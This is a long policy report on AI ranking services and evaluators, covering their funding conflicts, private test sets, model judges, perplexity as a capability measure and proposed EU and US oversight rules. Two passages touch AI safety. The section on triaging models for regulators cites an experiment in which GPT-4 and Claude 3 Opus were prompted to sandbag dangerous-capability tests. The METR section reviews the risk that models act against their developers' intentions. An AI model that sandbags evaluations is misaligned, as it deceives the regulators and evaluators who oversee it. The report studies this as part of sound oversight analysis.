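Arena and Artificial Analysis sell services to companies whose models they rank. Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute rely mainly on donations. However, Epoch AI was once slow to disclose that a developer had paid for a benchmark, and the institute campaigns on the issues it grades. Outsiders can usually read how each ranking works, but reproducing one is much harder because many of the questions and votes are private.

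### What Arena sells to developers

Arena launched its first commercial product, a service called AI Evaluations, in September 2025. According to LMArena's *New Product*, the service offers developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on the site's votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that customers pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use. Developers can use the service to test unfinished models before launch.

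Arena's annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. An annualised figure scales up recent sales to a full year, so the June figure means about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports the chief executive's caveat that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur as a subscription would. A month with many model launches could therefore inflate the annualised figure.

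Arena's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations to improve their models. Sacra infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few large customers, mainly leading developers, supplied most of its early revenue. If ten customers paid equal shares of the $100 million in annual revenue, losing one would cost Arena $10 million a year.

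Arena also helps developers improve the models it ranks. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, told reporters that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell human feedback that developers use in training. In addition to ranking models, Arena has started choosing which one should answer each customer request, through its Max product.

Design Arena, another ranking site, has the same business model as Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the site reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from contracts with leading AI developers.

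### Arena's investors and promises

Arena has raised $450 million in three rounds:

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | – | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took part in all three of Arena's funding rounds, according to Sacra, Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It also owns shares in OpenAI. In 2025, the year it first invested in Arena, a16z published the survey of technology chiefs that likened rankings such as Arena's to Gartner's Magic Quadrant. That comparison can be read partly as an investor's praise for a company it had invested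 in.

Other Arena backers have invested in different developers, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI. They are therefore unlikely to agree on which model should win, but they would all benefit if more developers paid Arena.

When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep giving a sizable portion of its battles to public and open-source models, to keep key datasets public, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

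Sacra argues that Arena has its own interest in keeping these promises, because developers would stop valuing its evaluations if they thought rivals could buy a better rank. That is a good reason for Arena not to alter votes, but it is less reassuring about advantages that paying customers get openly. A developer that buys more private evaluations can learn more about what voters like before it chooses a version to release. Its public score could then rise even if Arena counts the votes fairly.

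### Artificial Analysis and its backers

Artificial Analysis's founders told Latent Space that the company has two main sources of income. Businesses subscribe to reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay for a model by the request. The company also runs private tests, sometimes for the AI developers it ranks. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron said that customers can't buy better results.

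The founders gave less detail on the cost of testing. When the host asked whether developers gave discounts, the founders said "there is a mix". Free or cheap access saves the company money, but a developer that wants a score on launch day has to provide some kind of access anyway.

The company uses anonymous test accounts to catch developers that supply a better model for testing than the one they sell. But it can run this check only once the model is on sale, when the launch-day headlines may already have appeared. The accounts also provide no check on the company's own choices of tests and weights, where a wish to please customers would be hardest to detect.

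Artificial Analysis names eight backers on its website but doesn't disclose how much they invested. Several have had senior roles at companies whose models it ranks. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta's AI division in 2025, and Charlie Songhurst joined Meta's board the same year. Adam D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board. Another backer, Clem Delangue, runs Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models.

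Two more backers are involved in media that cover the company. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, hosted the Latent Space interview in which the founders explained their safeguards. The episode's introduction calls Artificial Analysis "the independent gold standard for AI benchmarking". Andrew Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, whose newsletter covered a new version of the index in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

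A reader who sees the word "independent" in either outlet should know that somebody connected with that outlet has invested in the company. These investments don't show that an investor has influenced a score, and small stakes in a start-up may give their owners little say in how it runs.

### The FrontierMath episode

The best-known dispute over funding involved Epoch AI, which has much less commercial income. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems from professional mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the work.

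In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, accepted that Epoch AI should have been more open, but said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

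Epoch AI then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For a set of 50, Epoch AI would give OpenAI the questions but keep the solutions to itself. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the rest, this could be a sign that its developer had trained it on the other solutions.

A test of 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy, though. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would be expected to solve 12 or 13 of the 50, give or take about six, so it could solve only seven through bad luck. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and the two tests used different settings and sets of problems.

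Epoch AI now says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, and it refers readers to a separate transparency page for details of dedicated grants and commissioned work. Readers can therefore look for a developer's involvement before relying on a score, whereas the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath had no way to look for it.

### Campaigners and advisers

The Future of Life Institute has a different conflict of interest. It wants governments to regulate advanced AI, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Its 2025 safety indices graded companies partly on how they engaged with proposed safety regulation. A company could therefore lose marks for opposing a law the institute supported.

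The institute can have policy goals and still grade fairly, just as a road safety charity can sensibly mark down cars without seat belts while campaigning for seat belt laws. Its main safeguard is that outside experts set the grades and it publishes the evidence they use. But the institute chooses the experts and the indicators, so a sceptic has reason to look at the evidence for each domain as well as the overall grade.

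The institute's donors don't seem to have bought good grades for their own companies. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, years before he founded xAI, which received a failing grade in the latest index. The institute's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

The Center for AI Safety has a more direct tie to a developer. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. xAI's Grok ranked third of eight on the center's Risk Index, but the individual test scores are public, so anyone can see which results produced that rank.

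### What bond ratings suggest

Credit rating agencies are a useful comparison. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and most now charge the companies that issue the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied what happened when one agency started charging issuers.

In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged the investors who read its ratings. S&P began charging issuers in 1974. The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after the change. This helps separate the effect of payment from changes in the economy, which should have affected both agencies' ratings.

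While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees and bonds of lower credit quality, so payment is a more convincing explanation than a general change in how S&P assessed bonds.

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits Arena's paid service fairly well, because the customer has an interest in the result and the rater wants repeat business. Arena's position may be worse in one respect. A credit rating agency has thousands of issuers and can lose one without much harm, while Arena seems to depend on a few large developers.

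Leaderboards have some protection against favoring paying customers that bond ratings lack. A rating agency can please every issuer by grading them all generously, but a leaderboard can rank only one model first. Moving OpenAI up would push down Google or another paying customer, which would have the motive and the technical staff to investigate. Developers that don't pay have less leverage, so bias against small or open-source developers is the greater danger.

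Users can also check a model ranking sooner than a credit rating. A company can try two models on its own work within days, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. Arena counts votes using a published formula, whereas a bond rating depends more on analysts' judgement. But Arena still decides which votes to filter out, how often to show each model and which version of the ranking to display first. Credit rating agencies also have legal duties that AI aggregators largely lack.

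### Has payment changed a ranking?

The evidence covered here points to an incentive but includes no known case of a developer buying a better rank. Sacra warns that even the perception of commercial influence could damage Arena, but gives no example of a payment changing a result. Singh and colleagues found that large developers had more access to Arena and its data, but the study's data predate the paid service.

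Researchers could test for an effect much as Jiang and colleagues did, by comparing each developer's position on Arena before and after it became a customer, and using another aggregator's results to allow for real improvements in its models. If paying developers consistently gained on Arena but not elsewhere, that would be a warning sign. It wouldn't prove that payment caused the gains, because a developer might start paying at the same time as it decides to design its models for Arena's voters.

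The study would need the date each developer started paying and how much it spent. Arena has named some customers, but the names alone aren't enough. Publishing the dates and rough amounts would be a stronger safeguard than another promise of neutrality, because outsiders could test whether the payments affected the rankings.

### Questions the public can't see

The scores themselves are hard to check for a different reason. If an aggregator publishes its questions, they can end up in the text that developers use to train a model, which may then remember the answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

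Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on private test sets, which keep the questions or answers from the public. When it announced version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, it said it was giving these sets more weight "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). They made up 40% of that version and 45% of version 4.3, released later that month. Four tests accounted for the 45%: AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and AutomationBench-AA. Updated versions of the same tests still make up 45% of version 5.0.1. Outsiders can therefore read what nearly half the index is supposed to measure, but they can't rerun that part in full.

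Published samples help outsiders check a little of the work. In January 2026 the founders told Latent Space that they had released 10% of AA-Omniscience. If that share still applies, about 300 of the current 3,000 questions are public. A researcher who ran Claude Fable 5.2 on those 300 would get an accuracy within about five percentage points of the model's true score, 19 times out of 20. That would catch a gross error but couldn't confirm a close ranking. The public questions are also the easiest for a developer to have used in training.

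To test a commercial model, an aggregator usually has to send even private questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly replacing these questions and limiting how often they are used. Keeping the answers on a separate server, as CritPt does, also gives some protection, but a developer could still pay experts to solve the questions.

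### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues, several of whom are at Stanford, propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content stays private and its design is made public. The content includes the questions and answers, while the design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

They take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as their model. Its publisher keeps questions still in use secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly keeps the photographs secret when it tests face recognition software, but publishes detailed results. It has no commercial stake in which company scores best.

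Two AI leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and Scale AI's SEAL, fall short in different ways. HELM publishes its questions, the models' answers and the scoring software, so outsiders can rerun the tests, but developers can also train on the published material. SEAL keeps its test sets secret, but Scale AI also sells training data to developers, who could receive material that resembles the tests. Meta, whose models SEAL ranks, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

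The same problem could affect part of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis takes GDP.pdf, a test that makes up 5% of the index, from Surge AI, another company that sells training data. But the test is public, so any developer can study it, whether or not it buys from Surge AI.

Truong and colleagues are less clear about scoring rules. They want the public to know how a benchmark produces its scores, but they would keep its content private, and they define content to include the rule that combines individual results into a total. Hiding that rule can discourage gaming. For example, an aggregator could announce two possible sets of weights, one favouring coding and the other favouring a low hallucination rate, without saying which it would use. A risk-averse developer would then have to work on both.

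Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its index, so readers know that hallucination counts for only 5%. If the company hid them, a change that happened to help a paying customer would be much harder to notice. It would be better to publish the weights and let an outside auditor inspect the private questions under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could confirm that the questions match their description and that a sample of scores is correct.

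### Models that mark their makers' work

Even if every question were public, people would still dispute the grading. Five tests that make up 60% of the Intelligence Index use language models for at least part of their grading. In some of these, the model only checks whether a short answer matches the correct one. Bias is a greater concern when a model judges which of two business reports has the better analysis, especially if the judge's developer also made the model that wrote one of them.

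In January 2026 Artificial Analysis used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge for GDPval-AA, a test of office work. According to the Latent Space episode summary, extensive testing found no bias towards Google's models. Artificial Analysis has nevertheless moved to a panel of judges, and AA-Briefcase now uses panels with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The company assigns each decision to a single judge instead of having the panel vote, and it spreads the work evenly across the panel. The same judge checks a given pass-or-fail requirement for every model.

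Suppose a judge is fair except that, when two reports are equally good, it picks its own developer's report 60% of the time. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has no judge on the panel, so it would not benefit from this bias.

| Contest | Google judge only | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Google against Anthropic | Google wins 60% | Even |
| Google against Moonshot | Google wins 60% | Google wins 53.3% |
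| Anthropic against Moonshot | Even | Anthropic wins 53.3% |

The panel removes Google's advantage over Anthropic because the biases of their judges cancel out. But both keep some advantage over Moonshot. Their 53.3% win rate against it equals about 23 Elo points, which would add less than 0.2 points to the index if the same bias affected the whole AA-Briefcase rating. A single biased judge would give an advantage of about 70 Elo points, or 0.5 index points.

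The bias in this example is therefore too small to explain most gaps between Moonshot and the leaders, although it could matter when scores are close. Artificial Analysis could measure the real bias by publishing each judge's results separately. Readers could then see whether Anthropic's judge ranked Claude first while the other two did not.

Some tests outside the index still have one judge. Gemini 4 Argon alone compares the videos in Code2Video-AA, and OpenAI models grade two health tests. Forty per cent of the index doesn't depend on a judge model because software checks the work, for example by running the code a model has written.

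### What each aggregator discloses

Arena has published its ranking software but, according to its own policy, releases only a fraction of its data. Outsiders can check that the ranking formula works on the released votes, but they can't confirm the current ranking without the rest of the data. Arena nonetheless claims in the same policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Truong and colleagues overstate Arena's openness when they write that it releases all its prompts, answers and votes.

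Epoch AI's public logs let outsiders check individual answers on most of the tests it runs. The exceptions are MATH Level 5, because of discussions about copyright, and FrontierMath, where readers can see results for only ten public questions.

| Aggregator | Money and ties | Questions or evidence | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Total revenue, main investors and some customers | A fraction of conversations | Ranking software and a fraction of votes |
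| Artificial Analysis | Types of customer and names of backers, but no amounts on its company page | Public tests and samples of some private ones | Weights, judges and many of the instructions they receive |
| Epoch AI | Main sources of funding, with a page on commissioned work | Ten FrontierMath problems | Software, and full logs for most tests it runs |
| HELM | Stanford University project | Nearly all questions | Models' answers and scoring software |
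| MLCommons | Consortium that includes ranked developers | 12,000 practice prompts per language, but not the official ones | Grade thresholds |
| Future of Life Institute | Major donors | Indicators and the evidence behind them | Grades for each domain |

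## What could regulators use rankings for?

Officials could use AI rankings to shortlist software and to spot models that need closer study. Rankings work poorly as legal thresholds, because the company that publishes an index could change which models the law covers just by revising its tests. They also can't replace an audit, since developers don't release much of the evidence about a model's safety.

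### Buying AI for a public service

A benefits office choosing a chatbot to answer claimants' questions could use a ranking as many companies do, to narrow a long list of models to a few worth trying. The total score on the Intelligence Index would be a poor guide, because coding and science make up half of it. Artificial Analysis also publishes hallucination rates, which matter more here because a wrong answer could cost a claimant a month's rent.

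A tender that required "a top-three model" would soon be out of date. Gemini 4 Carbon lost first place within three weeks, and public tenders often take months. EU procurement law also requires contract award criteria to relate to what the authority is buying, and a model's score on research-level physics has little relevance to housing benefit work.

Specialised work may have no suitable benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the weaknesses of AI tests, cites a study that compared what medical staff said they needed from AI with the clinical benchmarks then available. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks that staff wanted most urgently.

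The benefits office would learn more from its own test. It could write 200 questions based on real cases, have experienced staff check the answers, and put the questions to each shortlisted model. A test of that size would usually be enough to distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, but not from one that is right 87% of the time.

### Deciding which models to examine first

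A regulator can't study every new model closely, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them deserve a thorough examination. If a rule based on public scores flags nine of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, the regulator would have 28 models to examine instead of 200, but it would miss one that deserved examination.

Those errors are acceptable in a first look but not in a legal limit, because the same rule would needlessly burden the developers of 19 models and exempt one model that needed scrutiny.

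General capability scores are a fairly good way for regulators to choose which models to examine. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to know more that could help someone build a biological weapon, so a high score is a reason to look closer, even though it isn't evidence of harm.

Public rankings also have an advantage over official tests because developers want to do well on them. On an official test, a developer that hopes to avoid regulation may deliberately make its model look weak, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment described by Eriksson and colleagues, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

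A developer would lose customers by hiding a model's general ability, but probably not by hiding how well it can answer questions about viruses. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a low score on a hazard test than of a low score on a coding test.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can warn the European Commission about a model by sending a "qualified alert" that gives its reasons. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A sudden jump on a leaderboard could prompt the panel to look into a model, but the panel would need more evidence to justify an alert.

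Public rankings would miss some important models because aggregators can test only what developers let them use. A powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff, for example, would not appear.

### Where benchmarks appear in EU law

The AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places but names no leaderboard and sets no pass mark. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, apply to those with "systemic risk". A model counts as one of these if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials can judge using benchmarks among other tools. The law presumes this if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model, although the developer can argue otherwise.

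The Commission can also designate a model that falls below that threshold. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A high rank could therefore support a designation but wouldn't trigger one automatically.

Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help developers of high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The scientific panel and the board of national representatives should both help develop new tests.

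The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, treats benchmarks as one method of assessing systemic risk, alongside attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models for these risks too. The code excuses a developer if it searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators, or if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. To use the second exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to want low scores.

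### Objections from the Commission's own researchers

Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, though they write in a personal capacity. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms they found into nine groups. Several affect whether a regulator could rely on a score.

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. One image model that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays was recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A regulator that relied on the original score would have approved a system that found patients doctors had already diagnosed.

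Another problem is that outsiders often can't replicate benchmark results. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for doing so. No more than 10 ran their evaluations more than once or reported whether differences were statistically significant. A separate study found that the developers of only nine of 30 models reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

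A benchmark's popularity is also a poor guide to its quality. A benchmark may become standard because it was released alongside a successful model, and researchers then keep using it because reviewers expect to see it. Eriksson and colleagues warn regulators against choosing benchmarks by how often people cite them. They also point out that most tests are in English, cover only text, and measure how often a model succeeds but not how it fails.

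The researchers conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances policymakers want. The examples support that, but the review can't show how common the problems are, because the researchers chose papers that criticised benchmarks and left out most papers that introduced new ones. The papers they collected also run only to 2024, before most of the tests now in the Intelligence Index existed.

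Eriksson and colleagues would prefer a standard method for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a particular use. They don't want regulators to abandon benchmarks, and they don't think everyone needs to use the same tests. With a standard method, an official could check a test's documentation, error rate and protection against leaks before relying on its results.

### Why an index makes a poor legal limit

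If a law passed in February 2026 had put extra requirements on every model scoring at least 50 on the Intelligence Index, it would at first have covered Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a private company, would then have unintentionally exempted the model when its revisions cut the model's score from 57 to 30.

Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying one version of the index in the law. But its questions would gradually leak, and its tests would become saturated.

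Random variation would cause disputes too. If the margin of error were one point either way, a model whose true score was half a point below the limit would score above it in about one test out of six, so its developer would have good reason to ask for a retest.

Counting the calculations used in training avoids some of these problems. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and no judge has to grade the model's answers. But the count doesn't measure what a model can do, and Eriksson and colleagues note that newer methods can produce more capable models with fewer calculations.

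### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure on 30 November 2026. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

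To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

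With this approach, any newly written text can serve as a test, so leaks are easy to avoid, and nobody has to write an answer key or rely on an LLM judge.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. This can make a model much better at repairing software without making it better at predicting text.

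The arithmetic supports Kaplan on gaming, although the two companies compete and each might prefer a measure that restricts the other more. A developer could alter a model so that it halves the probability of every likely token and spreads the remainder over tens of thousands of unlikely ones. The model's perplexity would rise from 4 to roughly 8, so it would appear to be much further below the limit. It would still rank the same token first each time, so a user who always got its first choice would notice no difference.

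Perplexity scores also can't be compared directly between developers, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, and another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 5.7, they have predicted the passage about equally well. Testers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character.

An aggregator that sees only a model's answers can't calculate perplexity, which requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Regulators would have to rely on developers' own figures or get access to those probabilities. With that access, perplexity could be a useful early warning during training, but it would be a weak basis for deciding which models a company may build.

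### What METR saw that a ranking could not

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to more than public scores when it examined part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

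METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic ranked first on both the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. This is consistent with METR's review, since a company can be ahead of its competitors and still have weak monitoring. But neither index could have revealed that weakness, because companies monitor their own systems and the evidence is in their internal records of what they caught and missed.

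Auditors with this kind of access could also answer questions that aggregators can only guess at. They could inspect training data to see whether it contained test questions, study models the company uses internally but doesn't sell, and compare its written safety policy with what its staff did when something went wrong.

Readers have to trust the reviewer, though, because people outside Anthropic and METR can't check what the withheld examples showed, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark. Such a review also depends on the company's cooperation unless the law requires it.

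### Who would do the testing in the US bills

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For aggregators, the main difference between the bills is who would examine the models.

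| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Revised since July | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Examiners | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |

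The original FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes it, that version would cover developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit of whether they followed their own safety framework.

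The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

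None of these thresholds depends on how capable a model is. A company with $3 billion in revenue could build the best model in the world and not need a continuous verifier. A public ranking could show officials that a smaller developer had caught up with the leaders.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by having government evaluators test models before a company released them or used them internally. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials would then have to measure that growth, and would face the same problems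 as with perplexity. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

The published summaries of the three bills describe no role for public leaderboards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, however, so an aggregator might still be hired under it. For example, Artificial Analysis could run a set of tests while another firm examined security and internal records. It could also apply for a licence itself, but it would have to explain its income from the developers it was judging.

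Licensed verifiers would face a similar conflict, because the bill would have each developer hire its own verifier. To monitor this, the July version would require an annual report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill partly because officials could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The threat of losing a licence would deter carelessness, but officials might discover unreliable work only after a model had done harm.

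Government testing would avoid that conflict and might be practical, given how few companies are involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases limits how effective a testing requirement can be. The SAFE AI Act would depend heavily on that capacity.

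Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so developers may need auditors before Congress decides.

### How deep should an audit go?

Audits can vary in thoroughness, so the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to state how much confidence their work justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the fourth they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

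The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general. It recommends the second level, which requires more access and relies less on what the company says, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It argues that publishing more information isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some security details confidential and outsiders may need expert help to interpret the rest.

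By this standard, a leaderboard isn't an audit at any level, because an aggregator usually sees only what a customer sees. METR's review, which covered one section of one report, would probably be near the bottom of the scale. Labelling it that way would help ministers and journalists avoid treating all outside reviews as equally reassuring.

The higher levels would be expensive and intrusive, and it isn't clear that anyone can yet carry out the fourth level. An auditor would need staff who understand the newest models, and many people with that knowledge already work for the developers. Starting with the lower levels is sensible, provided nobody describes a short inspection as proof that a company is safe.

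### Should aggregators have rules of their own?

Besides credit rating agencies, EU law regulates two other kinds of business that resemble aggregators. Administrators of financial benchmarks publish the interest rates and indices that determine payments under contracts. ESG raters score companies on environmental, social and governance issues.

| | Credit rating agencies | Financial benchmark administrators | ESG raters |
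|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 2009 | 2016 | 2024, applied from July 2026 |
| Conflicts of interest | Can't advise companies they rate, and must name those that supply over 5% of revenue | Must manage conflicts and have an oversight function | Can't also sell consulting |
| Methods | Publish methods and main assumptions | Publish methods and how they consult on major changes | Publish methods and their limitations |

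The 5% rule would be especially useful if applied to Arena. Arena has annualised revenue of $100 million, so it would have to name any ranked developer that paid it more than $5 million a year. Outsiders could then compare those names with changes in the ranking. The ban on advice would be more disruptive, since Arena's main product gives developers detailed feedback on their models.

The EU's rules for financial benchmarks would suit the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis already publishes the index's weights, but under these rules it would also have to explain how it consults users before a major revision. The EU adopted the rules after bankers manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate that determined loan payments around the world. Prediction-market contracts already pay out according to Arena's ranking, although the sums are tiny by comparison.

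Similar rules for aggregators would provide some of the benefits of an audit at a much lower cost. Readers can't tell from a score who paid the organisation that produced it, and the bond-rating study by Jiang and colleagues gives a reason to worry about such payments.

Cost is a serious objection to regulating aggregators. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis had just over 20 employees, so three full-time compliance staff would have added almost 15% to its workforce. Volunteers now maintain Stanford's HELM, and a registration requirement might lead them to close it. The EU's rules for ESG raters include a lighter temporary regime for small firms, and since January 2026 most smaller financial benchmarks no longer fall under the EU's 2016 benchmark law. Rules for aggregators could similarly apply only to those whose revenue from developers reaches a certain level.

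Another danger is regulatory capture. The people who know most about testing AI models work for developers and established aggregators, so they would probably have the most influence over the rules and could define good testing as whatever they already do. Governments could also interfere, for example by pressing an aggregator to change a test on which a favoured national company did badly. EU law bars officials from dictating the methods of credit and ESG raters, and rules for aggregators should include the same ban.

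Official approval could also entrench the aggregators that get it first. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominated the EU's credit rating market before it was regulated, and they still have most of it despite years of rules intended partly to encourage competition. A licence for AI rankings might persuade buyers to ignore a new aggregator with a better test of reliability.

Disclosure duties for the larger commercial aggregators seem worthwhile. They could cover major customers, investors, the terms of pre-release access and changes in method. Licensing would be hard to justify unless governments started relying on the scores.

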